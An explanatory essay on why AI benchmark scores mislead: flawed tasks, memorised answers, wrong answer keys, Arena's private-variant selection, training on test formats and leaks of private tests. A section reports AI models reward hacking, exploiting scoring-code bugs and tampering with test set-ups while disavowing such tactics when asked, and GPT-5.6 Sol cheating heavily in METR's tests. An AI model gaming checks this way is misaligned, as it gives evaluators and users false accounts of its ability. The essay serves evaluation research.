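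By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. In February 2026, it reported that 59.4% of them had serious faults:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes. One test tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task description.
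- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for work that the description did not mention. One task described a single fault, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks that were difficult for o3, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The flawed tasks number 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible to solve from their descriptions, a model with no other information about them could score at most 83.6%. The benchmark's limits may therefore have slowed progress near 80% as much as the models' limits did.

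Some models had information about the tasks that the descriptions did not give. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes during training.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorised. GPT-5.2 reproduced an official fix from a short hint, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the original code. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix from only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked for this, and people reviewed the strongest cases.

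These examples show that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks each model remembered, so readers cannot calculate c or tell whether the ranking would change. Exposure matters most on the faulty tasks. A capable model may solve a sound task without having seen it, but to pass a test that requires a function name the task doesn't state, it has to guess or remember the name. As models solve more of the sound tasks, a growing part of the difference between their scores may come from what they remember.

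### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. In the February audit, models questioned in the same way had shown fewer signs of exposure to SWE-bench Pro, and none had reproduced a complete fix. Over eight months, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of all tasks). In a separate review with five engineers per task, the number was 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

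If no model could pass a broken task, the maximum score would be about 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so that model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. One possible reason is weak tests, which accept incomplete fixes. The engineers named these as the most common fault in 9.4% of the tasks. Models could also have guessed unstated requirements or remembered the original fix. To correct the scores, a tester would therefore need each model's result on every task, and could not just subtract the broken tasks from the total.

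### Wrong answers in FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

In a test with a fixed answer for each question, errors in the answer key limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If a share f of the key is wrong and a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, it will score about (1 − f)p. If 20% of the key is wrong, a perfect model scores 80%, and a true gap of 5 points between two models shrinks to 4. A model that has memorised the key can exceed this limit by repeating the key's errors.

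FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected edition followed on 12 June. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar. The errors therefore seem to have affected the models to a similar degree. Scores from before the correction still cannot be compared directly with later ones.

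Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions across dozens of academic subjects. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientific research, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using its own AI tool and outside experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. For the remaining 20%, the right answer depended on interpretation. The test's creators later reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count. The reviews' results therefore differ partly because of how much disagreement it takes to call an answer wrong.

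The creators' selection method probably increased the error rate. They accepted a question only if leading models had failed it, and a model will usually fail a question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have wrong answers and that models solve 80% of the other 95. The filter removes 76 sound questions and leaves 19, along with all 5 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. Careful review could have caught these errors. But experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

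In *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, reviewed the whole test. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Not all the revised questions had wrong answers, since the review also covered notation and the written solutions. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. If nearly all the improvement came from those questions, they make up roughly a quarter of the test. The reviewers used answers from AI models to find suspect questions and help repair them, which may have favoured answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

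### Saturation

Even a benchmark with sound, unleaked questions becomes saturated once leading models can answer nearly all of them. The best MMLU scores rose from GPT-3's 43.9% in 2020 to above 90% by January 2025, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) gave this as a reason for creating a harder test. On GSM8k, which dates from 2021, the best models had scored above 95% by June 2024.

Newer tests can become saturated within months. Baack and colleagues note that leading AI conferences usually publish papers five to six months after the submission deadline. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by about 7 points a month. At that pace, the best score on a new test would rise by roughly 40 points between submission and publication.

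A benchmark can be saturated without being contaminated. The leading models in the GSM1k study did almost as well on problems they could not have seen as they did on GSM8k, so their high GSM8k scores reflected a real ability to solve such problems. GSM8k had become too easy to show which of them was better.

Near the maximum, even a perfect score may not establish a lead. Suppose one model answers 193 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly (97.5%) and another answers all 198. If the two were equally good, all five questions on which they differ would favour the same model about 6% of the time, so the lead falls just short of significance at the usual 95% level. On small benchmarks, a single question can also visibly change the score. Each of the 41 private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier is worth 2.4 percentage points.

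Small gaps near the maximum score can still matter to users. A model that scores 99% makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 98%, which is a large improvement for anyone who has to check its work. To detect that difference with two separate sets of questions, a tester would need about 1,130 questions in each. The answer key would also have to be exceptionally accurate, because errors in 1% of the answers could lower a model's score by as much as the gap being measured.

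## Raising a score without raising the ability

Developers know which benchmarks journalists, investors and customers watch, and can focus on doing well on those. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A benchmark is useful because scores normally rise with ability, and gaming it means raising the score without raising the ability.

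Both developers and models can raise a score without raising the ability being tested. A developer can enter many versions of a model and publish only the best result, or train the model on the format of a test. A model can exploit a flaw in a task or its scorer to get credit without doing the intended work, which is known as reward hacking. This can happen without any dishonesty by the developer, who may discover it only by reading records of the test.

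On a widely watched standard test, developers are more likely to prepare for the test and models are more likely to exploit its scorer. An extra point matters more to a developer there than on an obscure test, and the fixed format makes it clear what to prepare for. Many standard tests also use automatic scorers, much like the exercises on which developers train their models, so a model that learned to exploit scorers in training can do the same on the test. Developers face less public pressure over bespoke tests, but a developer that owns a test can prepare for it without anyone outside knowing.

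### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, should be hard to prepare for because it has no fixed questions. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that met weak opponents. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, which gives each model a strength π and assumes that

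P(A beats B) = π_A/(π_A + π_B)

A model with a strength of 3 should beat a model with a strength of 1 in 75% of votes. Arena's software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable and converts them to points. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 20 points means 53%. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the software can estimate how A would do against C even if voters never compared the two directly.

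Arena's rating system works only if the votes are a fair sample and the mix of prompts stays much the same. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that Arena retires early keeps a rating earned on the older mix. Arena listed 47 of its 243 public models as retired, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing.

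Positions near the top can also depend on very few votes, so even a small bias in the ratings can change the order. Researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. In those two unusual votes, a leading model had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

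### Private testing before a release

Arena lets developers enter unreleased models under anonymous labels. Singh and colleagues examined battles recorded between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's image leaderboard. Developers saw their variants' ratings and did not have to publish them. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the model that followed Meta's 27 tests entered the public leaderboard in second place.

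If all 27 variants were equally good, chance would still spread their measured ratings around the true value, and the highest would be, on average, 2.0 standard errors above it. When opponents are evenly matched, the standard error of a rating based on n votes is about 347/√n points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes. The table shows how much chance raises the highest rating on average.

| Equally good variants | Best rating above the true one, in standard errors | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
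|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.2 | 25 points | 14 points |

A developer that enters only one model gets no such bonus on average. A 22-point lead raises the expected win rate only from 50% to 53%, but it can move a model several places. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different labels, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

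Most of the researchers behind the study worked at Cohere, a model developer that had complained to Arena about how seldom its models appeared. Arena, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two copies overlapped. That is correct, since a gap of 17 points is only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference. But a developer that may choose between two copies can benefit from this noise.

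The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but their paper reports the results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the simulated gain depended on how much Singh and colleagues had assumed the variants differed. By LMArena's own analysis, choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table. New votes then reduce this bonus. If a model's rating combines 3,000 votes from before the choice with 3,000 from after it, half the bonus is left.

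LMArena also argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. If the 27 variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points and each variant has 1,000 votes, the highest measured rating will be about 37 points above the average variant. About 13 of those points are luck and will disappear with new votes. The other 24 will remain because Arena's voters do prefer this variant, but it may be no better at anything else. A competitor that could enter only one version could not select its best variant this way.

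The two sides also disagreed about whether competitors had that chance. LMArena wrote that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could enter several. Both accounts may be true, because a policy open to everyone still favours companies that have many versions to test.

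### Access to Arena's data

Developers also receive prompts from Arena, since their models have to answer them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all battles, while no model from the small company Reka took part in more than 3.3%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

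LMArena also objected that the study put the share of open models at 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because they use different definitions of "open". Singh and colleagues gave about 9% for fully open models and separately listed models with only their weights published. Together the two groups come to 38.6%.

To measure how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a small Cohere model three times, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of a Llama model. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%. On MMLU, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data had not added to the general knowledge that MMLU tests.

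LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts marked by an AI model, so the experiment does not show what would happen with Arena's human voters. Singh and colleagues note that rankings on ArenaHard correlate very closely with Arena's own. They also found that 7.3% of Arena's prompts from December 2024 came back word for word in January 2025, so a developer with one month's prompts already has some of the next month's.

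It is debatable whether such training counts as gaming. Real people typed these prompts, and a model that answers them better is more useful to those people. The higher score is misleading if readers take it as a sign of general quality, which is how many companies present it.

### Arena's later rules

Meta's Llama 4 entry on the LMArena leaderboard caused a separate dispute because it differed from the model Meta released. Willison (2025), a programmer, quoted LMArena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised for human preference. The released version did much worse when it joined the leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*.

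In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 new votes. By 30 April 2026, the rule in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* covered every model that had been through anonymous testing, however few variants the developer had tested. Such a score stays "preliminary" until the model has "enough" new votes, a number the policy does not specify. A developer that wants a rating on the day of release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be tested again.

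Arena did not adopt Singh and colleagues' most far-reaching proposals, which were to publish the score of every variant and limit each developer to about three at a time. Developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. The new rules should remove most of the luck from a published rating. But readers still can't see how many variants the developer tried, and they would need that number to judge how closely the model fits the preferences of Arena's voters.

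Arena also has a commercial interest in good relations with developers. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it had raised $150 million and that it earns its revenue by selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. Its customers included OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models it ranks.

### Choosing the best configuration

Developers can also pick the best of many results on ordinary benchmarks by trying different harnesses, prompts and settings on one model. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) describes the resulting imbalance in launch tables, where the new model gets a fresh test, the latest harness and a long search for good settings, while its competitors may appear with older scores copied from elsewhere.

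Large differences between tables do not prove that anyone searched unfairly. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Marie found that Meta had published 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. Meta reported higher scores for its competitors' models than Anthropic did, so the gap probably comes from a different test version or procedure.

### Training for the format of a test

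A developer can also prepare a model for the kind of task a benchmark contains without using the benchmark's questions. It might add multiple-choice exercises to the training data, or choose data sources by how much each raises MMLU scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They do not consider it cheating, as training on leaked questions would be, because the model may learn something useful. But it makes scores hard to compare when developers do different amounts of it.

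Researchers compared open models trained before November 2023 with those trained after it. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, the newer ones scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 17 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training, on multiple-choice questions for MMLU and on worked mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer ones no longer had a clear advantage. This suggests that the newer models' lead came largely from earlier practice on similar tasks rather than from better ways of building models.

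A second experiment supports the explanation that the newer models had had more practice. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models did no better than older ones when the evaluator compared the probabilities the models assigned to whole answers. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with MMLU-style lettered options, the newer models did better. The content had not changed, so the advantage came from familiarity with the format.

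Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) turned the adjustment into a general method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Before each test, the evaluator trains every model on the same practice material for that benchmark. They applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks and used Kendall's τ to measure how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The training raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of pairs on average instead of 76%.

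Unequal preparation therefore seems to cause part of the disagreement between benchmarks. This fits Desai and colleagues' finding that tests that share a format rank models more similarly than tests that share an aim. However, closer agreement does not show that the new rankings are right. All 24 benchmarks may now reflect some general capacity, such as model size, and hide real differences in particular skills.

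Equal preparation also changes what the score measures, which becomes how well a model could do after training for the task. That is useful to a company that plans to train a model further. The ordinary score, which includes the effect of any practice the developer gave the model, is more useful to someone who will use the model as it comes. Outsiders also can't prepare many commercial models this way, because they aren't able to train them.

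### The ImageNet replication

For years, researchers tuned their systems to the same ImageNet photographs and published the changes that raised the score. If heavy use always ruined a benchmark, ImageNet should have been among the worst affected. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs by the original procedure and ran existing systems on them.

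Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, but the order of the systems hardly changed. An improvement of 1 point on the old photographs went with an improvement of about 1.1 points on the new ones, so later systems kept their lead over earlier ones or extended it slightly. If researchers had merely been fitting their systems to the old photographs, the later systems should have lost more accuracy than the earlier ones.

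The new photographs were probably a little harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the photographs whose labels people had agreed on most often, the fall in scores disappeared. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a statistical flaw in how the old and new photographs had been matched for difficulty. After they corrected it, only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point fall remained unexplained. Goodhart's law therefore affected ImageNet far less than one might expect, and the models' ranking changed less than their scores.

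The ranking may have survived because the competitors prepared in much the same way. Most systems learned from the same 1.2 million training photographs, and researchers by convention did not train on the photographs used for comparison. Developers of language models, however, each choose their own training data and rarely publish it. Some may prepare their models for a given test much more than others do, which would raise those models' scores more.

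The closest equivalent for language models is GSM1k, a test built to match GSM8k. The leading models largely kept their scores on it, but some Phi and Mistral models dropped enough to change their rank among models with similar scores. The ImageNet result probably holds for language models prepared in similar ways and for large gaps between models. It gives much less reason to trust a narrow lead of one developer's model over another's.

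Hardt, who co-wrote both studies of preparation, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine. He has studied what went wrong with them and why they still drove progress.

### Reward hacking by models

Reward hacking became a practical problem for testers once models could write code and use tools. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the set-up. The models seemed to understand the tasks, since they disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them and acknowledged that users would not want them.

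Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards outputs that score well. Any behaviour that raises the reward becomes more common, whether or not the developer wanted it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts an example from OpenAI. A program for rating answers gave higher marks to those that mentioned creatures such as goblins. Models trained with it learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI used some of their answers to train later models, which did the same. On a programming task, a model can similarly learn to pass the automatic checks by whatever means works.

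Asking a model not to reward-hack may not help. MIRI also compares different prompts on the same task. The model reward-hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt, and in 95% when the prompt asked for only those methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The increase may be due to chance, but the request clearly did not solve the problem. Testers therefore have to check the records of each run for reward hacking and decide what to do with the runs where they find it.

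### How to score a run in which the model cheated

METR's estimate of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, can depend heavily on whether successes that came from reward hacking are counted. GPT-5.4's estimate was about 13 hours at first. After people reviewed the runs, it fell to about 6 hours without those successes, according to OpenAI.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. It estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating runs as failures, as it normally does, and more than 270 hours, about 24 times as long, when it counted them as successes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lower estimate would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

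METR also tried leaving those runs out. This removed the data for several of the longest tasks, and according to R&D World the estimate became 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Which of two models scores higher can also depend on how the scoring rule treats cheating. Suppose model C attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 as intended, cheats on 30 and fails 20. Model D attempts the same tasks, never cheats and solves 60. If cheated tasks count as passes, C leads by 80 to 60, but if they count as failures, D leads by 60 to 50.

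| Treatment of runs with cheating | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50% | 60% |
| Leave them out | 71% | 60% |
| Count them as successes | 80% | 60% |

Counting the runs as failures shows how often the model does the work as intended, which is what a customer wants to know. But it may understate what the model can do, because a model that found a shortcut might have solved the task properly without it. This matters to someone judging whether a model is dangerous. Counting the runs as successes means assuming that the model could have solved every one of those tasks, which is the most generous assumption possible. Leaving the runs out means assuming that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if models cheat mostly on tasks they find hard.

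A tester could instead repair the flaw and run the task again. That gives the most useful answer, but earlier models were tested on the flawed version, so the tester has to rerun them too.

Two testers who use the same rule for cheating may still get different results, because they can apply it only to the cheating they find. If a tester counted cheating as failure but caught only half of model C's 30 cases, model C would score 65% and overtake model D. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's unedited reasoning, which can reveal a plan to cheat that the finished work does not. A tester without such access would probably detect less cheating and report a higher score. A developer that tests its own model has an incentive not to look hard for cheating, because each case it finds lowers the score it can publish.

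OpenAI recommends that testers report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those decisions. A reader could then recalculate a score under another rule. A reader who sees only 13 hours for one model and 11.3 for another cannot tell whether the testers treated cheating the same way in both cases.

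## Private and regularly replaced tests

Testers can protect a benchmark by keeping its questions private or by replacing them regularly, and OpenAI advises them to use private or newly written tasks where they can. Publishing the questions lets anyone repeat the test and look for errors in it, but it also lets developers train on them. When the questions are private, readers have to trust the tester's account of the test. Replacing the questions regularly gives every model questions it hasn't seen, but scores from different years are then not directly comparable.

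### Public questions and held-out parts

Everyone has the questions and answers to a fully public test such as MMLU or GPQA Diamond, so a reader who doubts a score can run the test again. Publishing them also helps people find errors. FutureHouse could check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public. Most of the FrontierMath problems are private, so few outsiders could have found the widespread errors in them before Epoch AI's first notice, about 18 months after the benchmark was announced.

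Many testers publish some questions and hold out the rest. The published questions show what the test is like, and scores on the held-out ones are harder to inflate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that 12 of the 338 FrontierMath problems are public. Readers can open the records of runs on these 12 and see the prompt, the tools and the token limit. But 12 problems are far too few to check a model's overall score.

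A tester can also publish the questions and keep only the answers private, as GLUE did for four of its data sets. Developers then run their own models, which saves the tester money. However, a developer with the questions can pay experts to solve them, or collect similar exercises for training.

Combined indexes often mix public and private tests. Version 5.0 of the index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* has nine tests, and the five private ones carry 60% of the weight. Outsiders can repeat only the other four, which carry the remaining 40%.

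### ARC Prize's semi-private tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation divides the tasks in its puzzle tests into public, semi-private and private sets. Anyone may practise on the public tasks. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC-AGI-2 also has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks.

ARC Prize uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models for its main leaderboard. It holds the questions and answers and runs every model itself. Outsiders can see its test code, each model's settings and the models' answers to the public tasks, but they cannot see the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. A panel of three academics reviews the testing policy, but not each result.

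The foundation also restricts which models it tests. A commercial service must have more than $10 million in monthly revenue, because ARC Prize believes companies of that size are under pressure to build models that work well generally, not only on one benchmark. Smaller developers can submit results to a separate leaderboard, whose results ARC Prize does not normally verify.

Private testing is expensive because the owner of the questions has to run every model. ARC Prize has a policy of limiting a run to $10,000, and publishes the result of a single run instead of an average. But every listed run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 exceeded that limit.

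### How a private question can leak

ARC Prize calls these tasks "semi-private" because testing a model requires sending it the questions. When a tester uses a developer's own interface, the full question goes to the developer's computers, which may log it with the model's answer. If the developer later trains on its logs, its next model may learn from the question. Staff could also read the log and write similar exercises. The tester never sends the official answer, but a person or a strong model may be able to work it out.

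Web search can also expose private questions, because the model may type part of a question into a search engine. ARC Prize switches web search off for this reason. Epoch AI allowed it in a test on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, reasoning that the problems were not online and that mathematicians also look up papers. Allowing search gives the model more realistic tools but exposes the problems to more companies.

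The risk of a leak grows with each developer whose models are tested. ARC Prize's *Results* gives ARC-AGI-2 scores for models from 14 developers released between June and November 2026. If testing each developer's models carried an independent 2% risk of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 25% (1 − 0.98¹⁴).

ARC Prize therefore requires zero data retention, an agreement that the company will not keep the prompts or the model's answers, so that no logs remain from which a question could leak. But a tester cannot inspect the company's computers to confirm that it deleted everything, and ARC Prize acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time.

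ARC Prize checks for leaks by comparing scores on its public and semi-private tasks. Developers can prepare more easily for the public tasks, so if the gap between the two scores narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. The gap can also narrow without a leak if a model scores close to 100% on both sets.

### Claude Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention by default for its most capable models. It keeps prompts and answers for 30 days because some misuse is visible only across many requests, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. For instance, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different prompts in the hope that one will work.

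According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its private test set on Claude Fable 5 under this rule, and some other testers also withheld their private questions. The most secretive tests therefore could not include one of the strongest models.

A company can store a question without training on it. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can read those that automated systems flag as potentially harmful, and a log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. This arrangement probably suits a puzzle test better than a private test of dangerous knowledge, whose questions are more likely to be flagged and read.

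ARC Prize has since published scores for Claude Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though not on ARC-AGI-3, and an ARC-AGI-3 score for the later Claude Fable 5.2. This suggests that ARC Prize obtained terms it could accept. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary option that lets eligible customers use these models with zero retention, though Anthropic may change or withdraw the option.

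When a model's weights are public, a tester can avoid the developer's computers. For data security, Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath through the API provider Fireworks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Fireworks failed to answer so often that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 problems from the easier tiers instead of all 290 private ones, which made the standard error about 1.7 times as large. Epoch AI still had to trust Fireworks with the questions.

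### Fully private tasks

ARC Prize uses its fully private tasks only in the final round of a competition in which entrants' programs run without internet access. It notes that this rules out systems such as GPT and Claude, which run on their developers' computers. The tasks are very well protected, but they cannot be used to compare the leading commercial models.

Keeping a test's tasks secret also does not stop a developer from preparing for that type of task. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic could have trained the model in the skills and puzzle formats the test uses, but stresses that there is no proof that it trained on the tasks themselves. Opus 5 showed smaller gains on independent tests than on ARC-AGI-3. Such preparation may explain the difference,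 but the model may also have improved most at the skills ARC-AGI-3 requires.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A private test can favour a developer that has seen more of it than its competitors have. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had funded it, because their agreement required OpenAI's permission to do so. OpenAI gave permission shortly before it announced its o3 model. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that o3 scored 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. Epoch AI then named OpenAI as a funder, but did not explain until January 2025 how much of the test OpenAI could see.

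Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a planned held-out set of 50. Epoch AI could test any developer's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the agreement, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with them.

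In the discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that a held-out set "unseen-by-OpenAI" would allow independent checks. The description of the held-out set was misleading. *bruce's Shortform*, on another forum, linked to a statement from the project that the set did not exist yet, and Epoch AI later explained that OpenAI would receive the set's 50 problems without their solutions.

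No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath. But a developer that has 250 problems and their solutions can benefit without training on them, by choosing the model version and set-up that score best. The agreement, as Epoch AI described it, covered only training, and OpenAI's competitors did not have the same opportunity.

OpenAI also ran the o3 test itself, without Epoch AI's involvement. Epoch AI later ran its own tests with a different harness and 290 problems, whereas OpenAI's results may have come from a set of 180. These differences would have made the two organisations' scores hard to compare even if there had been no question about access.

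For Tier 4, Epoch AI withheld more of the test from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, but not the other 20. In two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 problems at least once, including five that OpenAI did not have.

| | Number of problems | Solved by GPT-5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had the problem and solution | 28 | 3 (11%) |
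| Epoch AI withheld both | 20 | 5 (25%) |

If access made no difference and the two groups were equally difficult, at least five of the eight solved problems would come from the withheld group about 18% of the time. The result therefore gives no sign that access helped GPT-5 Pro, although eight successes are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. It also does not settle what happened with o3. To run the test, Epoch AI had to send the withheld problems to OpenAI's computers, so their secrecy then depended partly on how OpenAI handled them.

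The newer open-problems edition of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* consists of unsolved problems, so there is no answer key to leak. Programs check any solution a model proposes. For this edition, Epoch AI sells access to the programs under a different policy, promising to offer it on equal terms and never exclusively. The drawback is that the test shrinks each time a problem is solved.

### Dated and rolling tests

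LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from contest websites and records when each one was published. Testers can limit a model's score to problems published after its training data ends. The problems are public and anyone can run the test, but the model should not have been trained on them. The method depends on the developer giving an accurate end date for the training data, including any data added late in training.

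To compare two models fairly, the tester has to use problems that are new to both. Suppose the websites supply 30 suitable problems a month, and the test takes place at the end of September. The tester can use 240 problems for a model whose training data ends in January, but only 90 for one whose training data ends in June. A fair comparison can use only those 90, which gives a standard error of 4.2 percentage points for a model that scores 80%.

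LiveBench, which covers several subjects, periodically replaces some of its questions. The new questions come from recent sources such as competitions, research papers and news articles, and LiveBench has kept the newest ones private for a time. Outsiders can therefore repeat older rounds in full, but can't fully repeat the latest round until its questions are released.

New questions do not prevent saturation if they are no harder than the old ones. ARC Prize goes further and introduces a whole new benchmark about once a year. ARC Prize (2025) released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, and ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) appeared on 25 March 2026. Yearly replacement was too slow in this case, because less than eight months later ARC Prize listed a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, in a table that omits the harness.

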